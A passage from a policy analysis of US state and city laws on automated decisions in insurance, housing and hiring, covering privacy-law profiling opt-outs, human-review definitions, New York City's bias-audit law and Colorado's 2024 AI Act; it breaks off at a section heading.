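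The appeals record is consistent with weak review of denials. Potter cites figures showing that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Federal rules already required a physician or another suitable professional to review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issued it. However, some appeals succeed because the treating doctor sends documents that the first reviewer never had, and the figures don't separate denials that involved software from those that didn't.

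A duty to read the record should prevent the 1.2-second review, but it won't ensure that the clinician disagrees with the software when it is wrong. A regulator could look for deference by checking how often clinicians overrule the tool and how often appeals then reverse their decisions. Colorado's audit logs might supply the first number if insurers record the software's recommendation separately from the clinician's decision, which the act doesn't specifically require.

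### The workers state law can't reach

These statutes do not protect most workers with employer health coverage, because their employers pay medical claims from company funds instead of buying insurance. About two-thirds of covered workers were in such self-funded plans in 2025, according to the employer survey by KFF, a health policy research organisation.

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefits, displaces state laws that "relate to" employers' benefit plans, but a savings clause preserves state laws that regulate insurance. In the Cigna case, the judge held that this clause protected California's clinician rule because the rule limits the bargains that insurers can offer. For example, a Californian can't accept a lower premium in exchange for letting software decide denials. But ERISA also forbids states to treat an employer's own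 plan as an insurer, so the savings clause doesn't protect the rule when the employer pays the claims, even if it hires an insurance company to process them.

Suppose two neighbours in Sacramento both have Cigna cards. One works for a bakery that buys a Cigna policy. The other works for a supermarket chain that pays its employees' medical bills itself and hires Cigna to process the claims. Cigna refuses the same scan for both. Under SB 1120, a clinician must consider the bakery worker's history before Cigna refuses. The supermarket worker has to rely on federal rules, which require the plan to consult a health professional when she appeals a medical judgement, but not before the first denial. Most of the patients in Cigna's estimate don't appeal.

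She might still have a case if her plan promises that a medical director will decide, since the patients suing Cigna under ERISA rely on such a promise. The remaining claims against UnitedHealth also depend on the company's own documents, because the judge found that federal Medicare law displaced several of the state claims. An employer or insurer can try to avoid such lawsuits by rewriting the promise.

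Self-funding lets an employer change the legal form of its coverage while workers keep the same card and network of doctors. Few employers can have chosen it to avoid AI laws, since more than 60% of covered workers were already in self-funded plans in 2014, a decade before SB 1120. Employers have other reasons to self-fund, such as avoiding state premium taxes and offering the same benefits in every state.

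Insurers could use one review process for both kinds of plan, which would extend California's rule to workers it doesn't legally cover, but software makes it easy to run two separate processes. The US Department of Labor could probably close much of the gap by requiring a clinician at the first denial, as it already does on appeal.

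## Privacy laws: the right to opt out of automated decisions

California's clinician rule helps a patient only if an insurer pays the bill. State privacy laws apply more widely, because they cover most large companies that hold data about a state's residents. Most of these laws also let people opt out of some automated decisions. In *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, a release from a technology trade association, Jones (2026) counts 23 states with a broad consumer privacy law. California passed the first in 2018. Nearly all the others share a template that no national body drafted.

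Under the template, people can see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them. They can also refuse certain uses of it, including profiling "in furtherance of" decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those about housing, credit, insurance or jobs. Most of the laws define profiling as automated processing that evaluates or predicts things about a person, such as their health, finances or reliability.

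### The bill that failed in Washington

California's privacy law began as a ballot initiative, which its sponsors withdrew when the legislature passed a similar bill. A second initiative rewrote much of the law in 2020, and regulators have added to it since. Francis (2025), in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, suggests that other states did not use it as a model because it kept changing.

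Other states copied a bill from Washington State rather than California's law. Washington legislators introduced the Washington Privacy Act in 2019 and in several later years but never passed it, largely because they disagreed about whether individuals should be able to sue companies that broke it. The bill took much of its vocabulary from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and it improved from one session to the next. Of the 19 state privacy laws that Francis counts up to 2024, 18 follow the Washington bill. Those 18 cover about 108 million people, compared with 39 million in California.

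Virginia was the first state to enact the template, in March 2021, less than two months after legislators introduced the bill. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and only after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. Reuters reported later that year that Amazon had drafted the bill. Francis also mentions coordinated lobbying in other states as a possible reason for the template's success.

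Lobbying explains Virginia's text better than it explains the laws that followed. Colorado and Connecticut kept the structure but defined the "sale" of data more broadly, made companies obey opt-out signals from a person's browser, and added protections for teenagers. Lobbyists are unlikely to have wanted any of these changes. Legislators seem to have valued a tested text that they could strengthen gradually, much as the states that copied NCOIL's credit act valued having the technical arguments settled in advance.

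The template also left out what companies feared most, lawsuits by individuals. Disagreement over such lawsuits stopped Washington's bill and kept a federal privacy bill from getting through committee in 2024, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In 2024, Vermont's governor vetoed a bill with a limited right to sue, then signed one without it in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*. The vetoed bill was stricter in other ways too, so the right to sue may not have been decisive. But Vermont's legislature added a statement that it would consider such a right if the attorney general did not get enough money to enforce the law.

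### The uniform act that no state passed

The Uniform Law Commission approved the Uniform Personal Data Protection Act in July 2021. The act let a company use data without asking if the use was "compatible" with people's expectations or interests. For an incompatible use, the company had to give notice and a chance to refuse, and it needed express consent if the data was sensitive. The act banned some practices. People could see and correct their data, but the act gave them no right to delete it or opt out of profiling.

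Legislators introduced the act in Nebraska, Oklahoma and the District of Columbia, but none of the three passed it. Nebraska enacted a version of the Washington template in 2024, and Oklahoma passed its own comprehensive law in 2026.

The Commission was late again, though this time by only a few months. Virginia had enacted the template in March 2021, and Colorado did so in July. A legislature that wanted its law to match other states' laws now had to choose the template, since the first state to pass the uniform act would have been alone in having it. The act had little else to attract supporters, because companies would have had to learn new categories and consumer groups would have got fewer rights than Virginians already had.

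### How alike the laws are

*Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Solove, 2026) finds that the laws have more similarities than differences. Jones reports the trade association's view that they form a growing patchwork and that Congress should replace it with a national framework. Both descriptions are fair. A company can use one system for requests to see or delete data in nearly every state, but it has to track many small differences in who is covered and what counts as sensitive. Some recent differences are larger. For example, New Jersey has banned entities of any size from selling sensitive data since June 30, 2026, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026).

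These laws protect a state's residents wherever a company is based, so companies can't escape them by moving. Treating people in every state alike is also fairly cheap in some areas. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes national companies that follow California's rules and honour the browser opt-out signal. But that signal covers only advertising and the sale of data. A person who objects to profiling usually has to ask each company separately, and has to know about the profiling before receiving the decision.

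### One word in the opt-out

Virginia's opt-out covers profiling used to further "decisions" with significant effects, whether or not software makes them. Connecticut's 2022 act otherwise followed the same template but covered only "solely automated decisions".

Suppose the landlord from section 1, whose program scores applicants from 0 to 100, has a leasing agent read each score and then press a button to accept or reject the applicant. In Richmond, an applicant could argue that she can opt out of the scoring because the landlord used the score to further its decision. In Hartford, the landlord could reply that the right does not apply because the agent made the decision. Francis notes that nobody has settled how little a person can do before a decision counts as solely automated, and that this uncertainty may affect whether companies involve a person.

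Where "solely" appears in a law matters as much as whether it appears. Texas puts it in the definition of profiling, which covers solely automated processing. The landlord's program calculates the score by itself, so it meets that definition even if an agent makes the decision afterwards. Utah and Iowa have no right to opt out of profiling.

Connecticut changed its wording in 2025, and since July 1, 2026, its opt-out has covered "any automated decision that produces any legal or similarly significant effect". This removes the landlord's easiest defence, but the phrase, unlike Virginia's, still requires an automated decision. If an agent studies the whole file, the applicant might still fall outside Connecticut's law. Vermont used the same wording in its 2026 act, according to Inside Privacy's *Vermont Data Privacy Bill Signed into Law*.

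A newer right applies after the decision. In 2024 Minnesota became the first state to let people question the result of profiling. The company must give the reason for the result and, where feasible, explain what the person could have done to get a different one. The person can also review the data and, if it was wrong, have it corrected and the decision made again. Connecticut copied this in 2025 but left out the advice on getting a different result and limited the second decision to housing. Vermont copied Connecticut's version with the same limits. A rejected tenant in Burlington will therefore be able to demand a new decision if the landlord's data was wrong, but a rejected borrower will not.

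Delaware's amendments, effective January 1, 2027, will let people ask for information about automated decisions. Companies above certain volumes will also have to assess the impact of profiling that leads to such decisions, according to *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, a law firm's alert of November 2026. Louisiana's new law, effective the same day, lets people opt out of "certain profiling". States are thus still copying one another, but they increasingly copy amendments from Connecticut and Minnesota as well as Virginia's original text.

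### What the exemptions take away

The laws list most of the decisions that matter to people in their opt-out provisions, but exemptions remove many of them. Every law except California's exempts data about employees, so Francis considers it unclear how far the opt-out applies to employment decisions, even though the laws name them. Most also exempt student records that federal law protects. After the 2025 sessions, 14 of the 19 laws still exempted whole financial companies because a federal privacy law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, already covers them. Many exempt hospitals and health insurers in the same way.

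The right to opt out may not protect housing applicants either. State privacy laws generally exempt data that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates, and landlords often buy applicants' scores from screening companies that operate under that act. If our landlord does so, the applicant in Richmond probably can't opt out after all, although she keeps her federal rights, such as the right to be told that a report counted against her.

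Some companies have tried to stretch the exemptions. Oregon's justice department worried about car dealers that arranged loans and then claimed that their entire business was exempt from the privacy law. Oregon and Minnesota responded by exempting only the financial data, and Connecticut and Montana narrowed their exemptions in the same way in 2025. The dealers' argument resembles Uber's in San Francisco, since in both cases a company interpreted a definition so that a law would not apply to it. States closed this gap faster than California closed Uber's, but only where the legislature was already rewriting its privacy law.

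### Colorado's three categories

Most of these statutes leave the courts to interpret their key terms. Colorado's attorney general has the power to write detailed rules and used it to address human review directly. The rules took effect on July 1, 2023, the same day as the statute.

The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Privacy Act Regulations* sort profiling by what people do in it:

- Solely automated processing has no human review, oversight or intervention.
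- Human reviewed processing has a person who looks at it but does not engage enough to qualify as "involved".
- Human involved processing has a person who gives "meaningful consideration" to the data or to the output, and who has authority to change or influence the outcome.

Whether a company may refuse an opt-out depends on the category. Suppose the landlord's building is in Denver and the applicant asks the landlord not to profile her. The landlord must honour her request if the program rejects people by itself, or if an agent glances at each score and approves it, because that is only human reviewed processing. If the agent actually considers her application and can overrule the score, the landlord may refuse, but must then tell her which decision is at issue, what data the profiling used and how it works, what part the agent plays, and how she can correct or delete her data.

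This puts nominal review in its own category and makes it useless as a defence. Careful review helps the landlord only by letting it refuse an opt-out request. The landlord remains under the law, and the applicant learns from the refusal that a score exists. *Section 4 CCR 904-3-9.03* of the Code of Colorado Regulations also requires companies to disclose in advance how they use profiling for important decisions. A regulator who doubted the landlord's account of its agents could start with these disclosures.

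The phrase "meaningful consideration" is the weak point because it requires no minimum time or training. It also applies to the data *or* the output, so an agent who thought hard about the score but never opened the file might meet the standard. In 2026, Colorado passed a separate act on automated decisions, and its rules are still in draft.

### California narrows its rule

California's 2020 initiative created the California Privacy Protection Agency and required it to write rules on people's right to opt out of "automated decisionmaking technology" (ADMT). The initiative did not limit that technology to systems that make decisions without human involvement.

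The California Privacy Protection Agency's early draft, *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decisionmaking or "substantially facilitate[s]" it. A score would substantially facilitate a decision if the person deciding used it as a key factor. The draft would therefore have covered the landlord's program if the agent used its score that way, even if the agent also read the file carefully.

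CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected in February 2025 that the agency was turning a privacy law into broad AI regulation. It argued that opt-outs should apply only to significant decisions made without human involvement. Governor Newsom also urged caution. That spring, the agency removed the word "facilitate", all references to AI, and the rules on behavioural advertising from its draft. Its board approved the revised rules 5–0 on July 24, 2025.

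The final rule covers technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decisionmaking. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition, under which a business substantially replaces human decisionmaking when it uses the output "to make a decision without human involvement". For human involvement to count, the reviewer must pass three tests:

1. She knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
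2. She reviews and analyses the output together with any other information relevant to the decision.
3. She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The tests look demanding for the reviewer in section 1, who spends 72 seconds on each of 100,000 applications. She would need training in what a score of 58 means and how often the program is wrong. She would have to look at the applicant's income and references as well as the score, a stricter requirement than Colorado's, which uses "or". A manager who disciplined her for overruling the program too often would undermine her authority. The agency set no minimum time, but it said that analysing an output includes devoting the time and resources the task needs.

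A company that passes all three tests for human involvement is exempt from California's rules on automated decision-making technology, whereas in Colorado it could only refuse opt-out requests. If a careful reviewer rejects a Californian applicant, these rules don't require the company to tell her that software scored her. The National Law Review told businesses that sufficient human involvement would let them use such tools and avoid the "burdensome compliance activities".

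### What the narrowing saved, and what critics said

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the agency's estimate of costs to business had fallen from $10 billion over ten years to $4.8 billion. Those figures cover the whole package, including cybersecurity audits, so the savings from the change to the ADMT definition alone can't be worked out from them. The agency put the benefits at $282 billion, but most of that comes from less crime as a result of better security, so the estimate is also of little use for judging the rules on automated decisions.

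Labour and consumer advocates saw a loophole in the rule, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's published replies to public comments, *FSOR Appendix B*. Some argued that a company could avoid the rule by giving a person "even glancing involvement", and that employers had already done this to avoid New York City's law on hiring software. Others cited evidence that people rely too heavily on automated advice, as the clinicians in section 5's experiments did. They wanted the rule to require that reviewers have enough time and resources for a real review, as well as authority.

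The agency answered that its standard depends on what the reviewer actually does, and that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage". Despite industry objections, it refused to replace "relevant" information with "necessary" information. It also refused to exempt software that searches applications for keywords, because a business could use such software to make a decision without human involvement. Calculators and spreadsheets are exempt only if they don't replace human decisionmaking.

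The agency reads the rule correctly. Cursory human involvement fails the second test, and a company that wrongly treats itself as exempt is breaking the law. The critics worry about who will find out, since the company is the first to judge whether its own reviewers meet the test and, as in section 1, applicants who get no notice are unlikely to complain. The agency can investigate, but it needs a reason to pick that company.

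The rules give the agency more information about software used on job applicants than on tenants. Companies must assess the risks of using automated processing to infer things about people seeking work, and the agency told commenters that profiling isn't limited to solely automated processing. Businesses must send summaries of their risk assessments to the agency by April 1, 2028, so an employer may still have to report its software even if its reviewers are attentive. The rules have no equivalent requirement for tenants, though a landlord might have to do an assessment for another reason, such as selling data.

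The rules also give businesses less reason to fake a review, because they allow a cheaper lawful alternative. A business can often replace the opt-out with an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. On section 1's figures, properly reviewing all 100,000 applications would cost the landlord $1 million a year. If it let the program decide and 5% of applicants appealed, the share that Cigna expected, reviewing the appeals would cost $50,000. Nominal review of every file would cost $60,000 and leave the landlord in breach. With appeals, the landlord would still have to notify applicants beforehand, give them an explanation on request and assess the risks. An honest landlord would probably choose appeals, and the remaining reason to fake a review would be to keep applicants from learning about the score.

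California's duties for automated decision-making technology (ADMT) begin on January 1, 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, so they have no enforcement record yet.

### A broader trigger for hiring in the same state

While California's privacy agency was narrowing its rule, the state's Civil Rights Council kept the broad verb "facilitate" in its employment regulations, which took effect on October 1, 2025. They cover any computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit, such as hiring or promotion, or that facilitates a person's decision about one. Examples include software that ranks CVs, scores a game or puzzle, or analyses an applicant's voice in a recorded interview.

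Suppose a warehouse company in Fresno gets 2,000 applications and its software ranks them. A trained recruiter reads the top 100 carefully, with the power to ignore the ranking, and hires 20 people. The privacy rules probably don't apply to those 100 applicants, because the recruiter passes the three tests. Nobody opened the other 1,900 files, so the software arguably rejected those applicants without human involvement and the company owes them the ADMT notice. The civil rights regulations cover all 2,000 applicants, because the ranking helped the recruiter decide.

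The Council could adopt a broad trigger because it attached few new duties to it. Its regulations apply the state's existing ban on employment discrimination to software and require employers to keep the data for four years. They don't give applicants notice or a right to opt out. An employer with a fair tool therefore has little to gain from falling outside the definition, and an employer with a biased one can't escape the rules by adding a human reviewer. Applicants can also sue, which the privacy rules on ADMT don't allow. The privacy agency's rule would have brought new paperwork to every company within its scope, so companies fought over the wording of its trigger.

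Under the Council's regulations, evidence that an employer tested its software for bias, or failed to, is relevant when someone sues for discrimination. Connecticut put a similar clause into its privacy law in 2025 and Vermont followed in 2026, so an idea from discrimination law is spreading through state privacy laws.

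## New York City's law on hiring software

Critics of California's privacy rules feared that companies could avoid them through a reviewer's "glancing involvement," and said that employers in New York City were already using this tactic. The city's Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, after two postponements.

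### The audit and the notice

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias by race and sex within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell each candidate who lives in the city that it will do so and which qualifications the tool will assess. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

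The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Under DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the audit requirement depends on where the job is, and covers jobs done at an office in the city, even part time, and remote jobs attached to a city office. The notice requirement depends on where the candidate lives, so an employer need not notify an accountant who commutes to Manhattan from Newark.

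Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The law also doesn't require the employer to do anything about a bad audit result. A biased tool may still break discrimination law, which a different city agency enforces.

### How an auditor calculates an impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose a Manhattan hotel company uses software to choose which applicants get an interview. It picks 100 of the 200 men who apply, a selection rate of 50%, and 60 of the 150 women, or 40%. The impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. The ratio for men, the most selected group, is 1.00 by definition. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

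Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 suggests discrimination worth investigating. If the software had picked one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.79. Local Law 144 doesn't mention this threshold, but employers' lawyers know it well.

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the formula in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a large gap. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a hotel, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the hotel interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for women based on interviews is 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25. An auditor may calculate that figure too, but the rule doesn't require it for a tool that only scores.

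### Three situations

The Council's definition covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and is used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In ordinary English, a ranking that a recruiter consults every day substantially assists her. DCWP's rules narrowed the phrase to three situations:

- The employer relies only on the software's output and considers nothing else.
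- The employer weighs the output together with other criteria and gives it more weight than any other single one.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that it reached from other factors, including a person's judgement.

DCWP said it had changed the definition between its first and second drafts "to ensure greater focus". The research institute Data & Society argued in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the second draft defined the tools more narrowly than the Council had intended. The final version widened the half of the definition that describes what counts as machine learning or AI, but kept the three situations.

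Suppose the hotel group gives each applicant up to 100 points: 40 from the software, 30 from an interview and 30 for work history. The law applies because the software counts for more than any other factor. If the group then gives 40 points to the interview and 30 to the software, the law no longer applies to that decision, although the software is the same and may be just as biased. The hotel group only had to change the weights in a spreadsheet, whereas the landlord in section 1 had to pay reviewers to avoid a "solely" rule.

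This doesn't always work, because the law covers screening at every stage. If managers, like the Fresno recruiter in section 6, open only the files the software ranks highest, the ranking alone eliminates everyone else. The first situation then applies, however much weight later interviews carry. An employer that says people make all its hiring decisions may be describing only the last stage.

The law also doesn't cover software that searches a bank of CVs or decides whom to invite to apply, because it protects only people who have applied for a specific position. An employer could therefore do some of its filtering before anyone counts as a candidate.

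### Who decides whether the law applies

Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it and doesn't have to report that decision to anyone. The city keeps no register of tools or central collection of audits. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which represents employers, advises that companies can properly say the law doesn't cover them as long as human managers play the predominant role.

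To tell whether an employer has to audit its hiring software, an outsider would need to know how much weight the employer gives each criterion. Usually only people inside the company can see this, and it may not be written down. Two employers could buy the same product, and only one might have to audit it. Applicants to the other would see the same online form but get no notice.

Enforcement has depended on complaints. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant would normally learn from the notice, so someone who never received a notice can provide little of this information.

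### What 155 students found

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested which audits and notices a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for them at 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

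Of the 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, or may have given its output too little weight for the law to apply. Others may have sent notices by email, which the law allows and which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for jobs. Some may have been waiting for an auditor, or have put the page where the students couldn't find it. Some probably did break the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't work out how many of the rest should have.

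Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers had no way to check these claims, and employers that reply to such a letter may not be typical.

Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.80. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.80, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A company with a low ratio has a reason not to publish, since the audit could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.80 in two categories, though they couldn't establish why.

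### Moving the software instead of the jobs

One employer in the survey kept its jobs in New York City but stopped using automated tools to fill them, while still using the tools elsewhere. Whether that counts as avoidance is debatable, since the law's supporters might welcome an employer giving up an unaudited tool. The case is also evidence against the California effect, because the employer didn't extend the city's standard to its other offices.

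None of the employers reported moving jobs out of the city. A company could assign a remote position to an office in Jersey City instead of Manhattan, and it would be hard to detect if some have. But relocating a job, even on paper, takes more effort than deciding that the software isn't the most important factor in its hiring decisions. Uber had to truck its cars away after California rejected its reading of the law, but nobody in New York was checking employers' readings closely enough to reject them.

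### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases. DCWP hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the auditors called the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

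No tribunal has tested the 17 potential violations, but the gap is too large to be explained by differences of interpretation. These were also the easy cases, because the evidence was on public websites. A review of web pages can't identify an employer that relies on a score and has wrongly concluded that the law doesn't apply to it.

DCWP accepted most of the recommendations. The most useful commitment is to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate, because that could show how much they rely on the scores in practice.

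Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became DCWP commissioner in January 2026 under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. His first priorities were hidden fees and subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). By November DCWP had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and WilmerHale was advising companies to inventory their automated hiring tools in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). It is unclear whether DCWP has fined anyone under Local Law 144.

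New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring software affects employees but does not change when the city's existing law on that software applies.

### The employers' objections

Employers disliked the law from the start. Soon after it passed, Freedberg, Ray and Paretti of Littler, a law firm that represents employers, predicted in *New York City Enacts Law that Hinders Use of Automated Tools* that it would make a wide range of hiring software "challenging, if not infeasible" to use.

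The complaint that the law is vague has merit. The second situation assumes that an employer assigns weights, but a recruiter who reads a CV with a score printed at the top couldn't say how much weight she gave each. The law also doesn't make clear whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting, so an employer can't calculate what a mistake would cost. So far, though, the vagueness has mostly helped employers, because they interpret the unclear parts themselves.

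The audits' statistics are also open to criticism. One of DCWP's own examples includes only 12 Asian women. Three scored above the median, for an impact ratio of 0.33, and one more would have raised it to 0.44. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Employers used this exception for about a fifth of the ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, mostly for Indigenous groups.

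An employer using a tool for the first time may rely on an audit of other companies' applicants, who may have been applying for different jobs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave open whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring process. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list problems with the data requirements, the demographic categories and the impact ratio. They work for a company that audits such systems, so they have no commercial reason to criticize audits.

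An audit also doesn't show how the employer's human recruiters would have done. A tool with a published ratio of 0.78 looks bad, but it may be an improvement on managers whose ratio would be 0.60 if anyone measured it. Employers can fairly object to publishing only the tool's ratio, but that is a better argument for measuring both than for measuring neither.

### Illinois and New Jersey

No state appears to have enacted New York City's combination of a yearly outside audit and a public summary. Illinois regulated hiring software before the city did. Its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, requires employers to tell applicants and get their consent before software analyses a recorded interview. A later amendment makes employers report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state, but only if they rely "solely" on the software to decide who gets an in-person interview.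 An employer might avoid that duty by having a recruiter watch a few seconds of each video.

Illinois took a different approach in 2024, when it amended its Human Rights Act with effect from January 2026. An employer may not use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion or dismissal if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, and may not use ZIP codes as a stand-in for a protected group. It must also give notice that it uses AI for these purposes, but the notice clause mentions only employees, so it is less clear whether applicants must be told. The act has no test of how much the software contributed, so it would still apply if the hotel group's software counted for 30 points out of 100 in Chicago.

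New Jersey came closer to copying the city. A 2022 bill would have made the companies that sell hiring tools responsible for yearly bias audits, but it didn't pass. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, mentions two further bills from 2026, S3263 and S4279. In December 2025 the state's civil rights agency used existing law to adopt rules on practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The rules specifically address automated hiring tools.

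Illinois, New Jersey and California's Civil Rights Council have thus all applied existing discrimination law to hiring software, with no threshold that an employer can avoid by changing how much weight it gives the software's output. This does not show that they learned from New York, since state discrimination laws were an obvious place to start. In New York itself, state legislators have proposed bills that would close the loophole in the city's law and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors, according to Fisher Phillips.

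The discrimination approach also has a drawback, because it relies on someone suspecting bias and bringing a case. Applicants in New York occasionally have published figures to start from, which applicants in Chicago lack, but employers with bad figures have good reason not to publish them.

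## Colorado's AI Act: passed in 2024, replaced in 2026

In May 2024 Colorado's legislature passed a statute more ambitious than the discrimination rules of Illinois and New Jersey. It would have required companies to look for bias in their own systems in hiring, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and other areas. The legislators behind it hoped that other states would enact nearly the same text. None did, and Colorado repealed the act in May 2026, before it had applied to any decision.

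### Legislators drafting for one another

The Uniform Law Commission was studying only government use of AI, so legislators who wanted a common text for private companies had to write their own. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator who had sponsored his state's privacy act, began gathering colleagues from other states in 2023. His Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group grew to about 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states, and the Future of Privacy Forum organised its meetings. Members listened to experts, compared definitions and returned to their states to introduce their own bills. The group could not approve a text, and its members did not vote as state delegations.

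Privacy law had spread in a similar way, but with AI, legislators coordinated before any state had a law to copy. Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of the Colorado Senate, introduced SB 24-205 in April 2024. It shared much of its wording with Maroney's bill and passed in about four weeks, whereas the Commission usually needs at least three years to get a text as far as a legislature. Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the bill but signed it on May 17, and published a letter asking legislators to rework it before it took effect in February 2026.

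### What the 2024 act required

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), an AI system was "high-risk" if it made a consequential decision or was "a substantial factor" in making one. The act defined "substantial factor" to include any output that assisted with a decision and could have changed it, so the landlord in section 1 would still have been covered no matter how carefully the leasing agent read each file.

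The main burden was a duty of care, borrowed from negligence law. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination", which covered both deliberate bias and unintended effects on a protected group. The law would presume that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it ran a risk-management programme, assessed each system's impact at least once a year and gave the required notices. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general. If the landlord's program turned down Hispanic applicants far more often than others with similar rent records, the landlord would have had to look for the disparity and deal with it, whereas New York City requires only that employers publish the ratio.

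The 2024 act also gave people an appeal to a human. Someone who lost out because of a high-risk system would have received the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal that had to allow human review "if technically feasible", unless the delay would harm the person appealing. The feasibility condition would have excused few companies, since a person can nearly always look at an application. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists meaningful human review among the things the 2026 replacement shifted towards, and some law-firm notes go further, wrongly saying the 2024 act had none.

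The 2024 act did not define human review, though, so a reviewer who glanced at the score and confirmed it would arguably have been enough. The act also relied on human review to exempt some tools altogether. For example, it exempted a program that flags a loan officer whose decisions have become unusually strict, if the program's maker did not intend it to override the officer's completed assessment "without sufficient human review".

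### The sister bills

Maroney's own bill passed the Connecticut Senate in 2024 and again in 2025, but died in the House both times, partly because Governor Ned Lamont opposed it. In Virginia, both chambers passed a similar bill early in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24, arguing that it would burden businesses and that existing laws already dealt with discrimination. In December 2024, Texas representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced a bill close to Colorado's, then replaced it. The version Texas enacted in 2025 drops Colorado's duty of care, which was mainly about effects, and instead forbids people to develop or use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the Texas law, a disparate effect alone does not prove intent.

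Even Virginia's bill, which came closest to Colorado's law, defined "substantial factor" differently, requiring the software's output to be the principal basis of the decision. If a leasing agent read the whole file and gave the program's score some weight among other things, the score would have been a substantial factor in Colorado but not in Virginia. A company that compared only the phrase would have missed the difference. A working group can agree on a term fairly easily, but its members still have to get the definition past different lobbyists and governors.

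The Washington privacy template did much better, probably because Virginia began with a privacy law that industry could live with and other states strengthened it later, whereas the AI group began with a strong text that each state then weakened or abandoned. Governors also had no reason to hurry, since they could wait to see what the duty of care cost in Colorado, which kept delaying the date it would take effect.

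Connecticut did pass an AI law in 2026, the CART Act, but its duties are narrower and include no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Since October 1, employers who notify the government of mass layoffs have had to disclose whether the layoffs involved AI, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The act also covers notice to people when employers use software to make decisions about them.

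### Delay, and xAI's lawsuit

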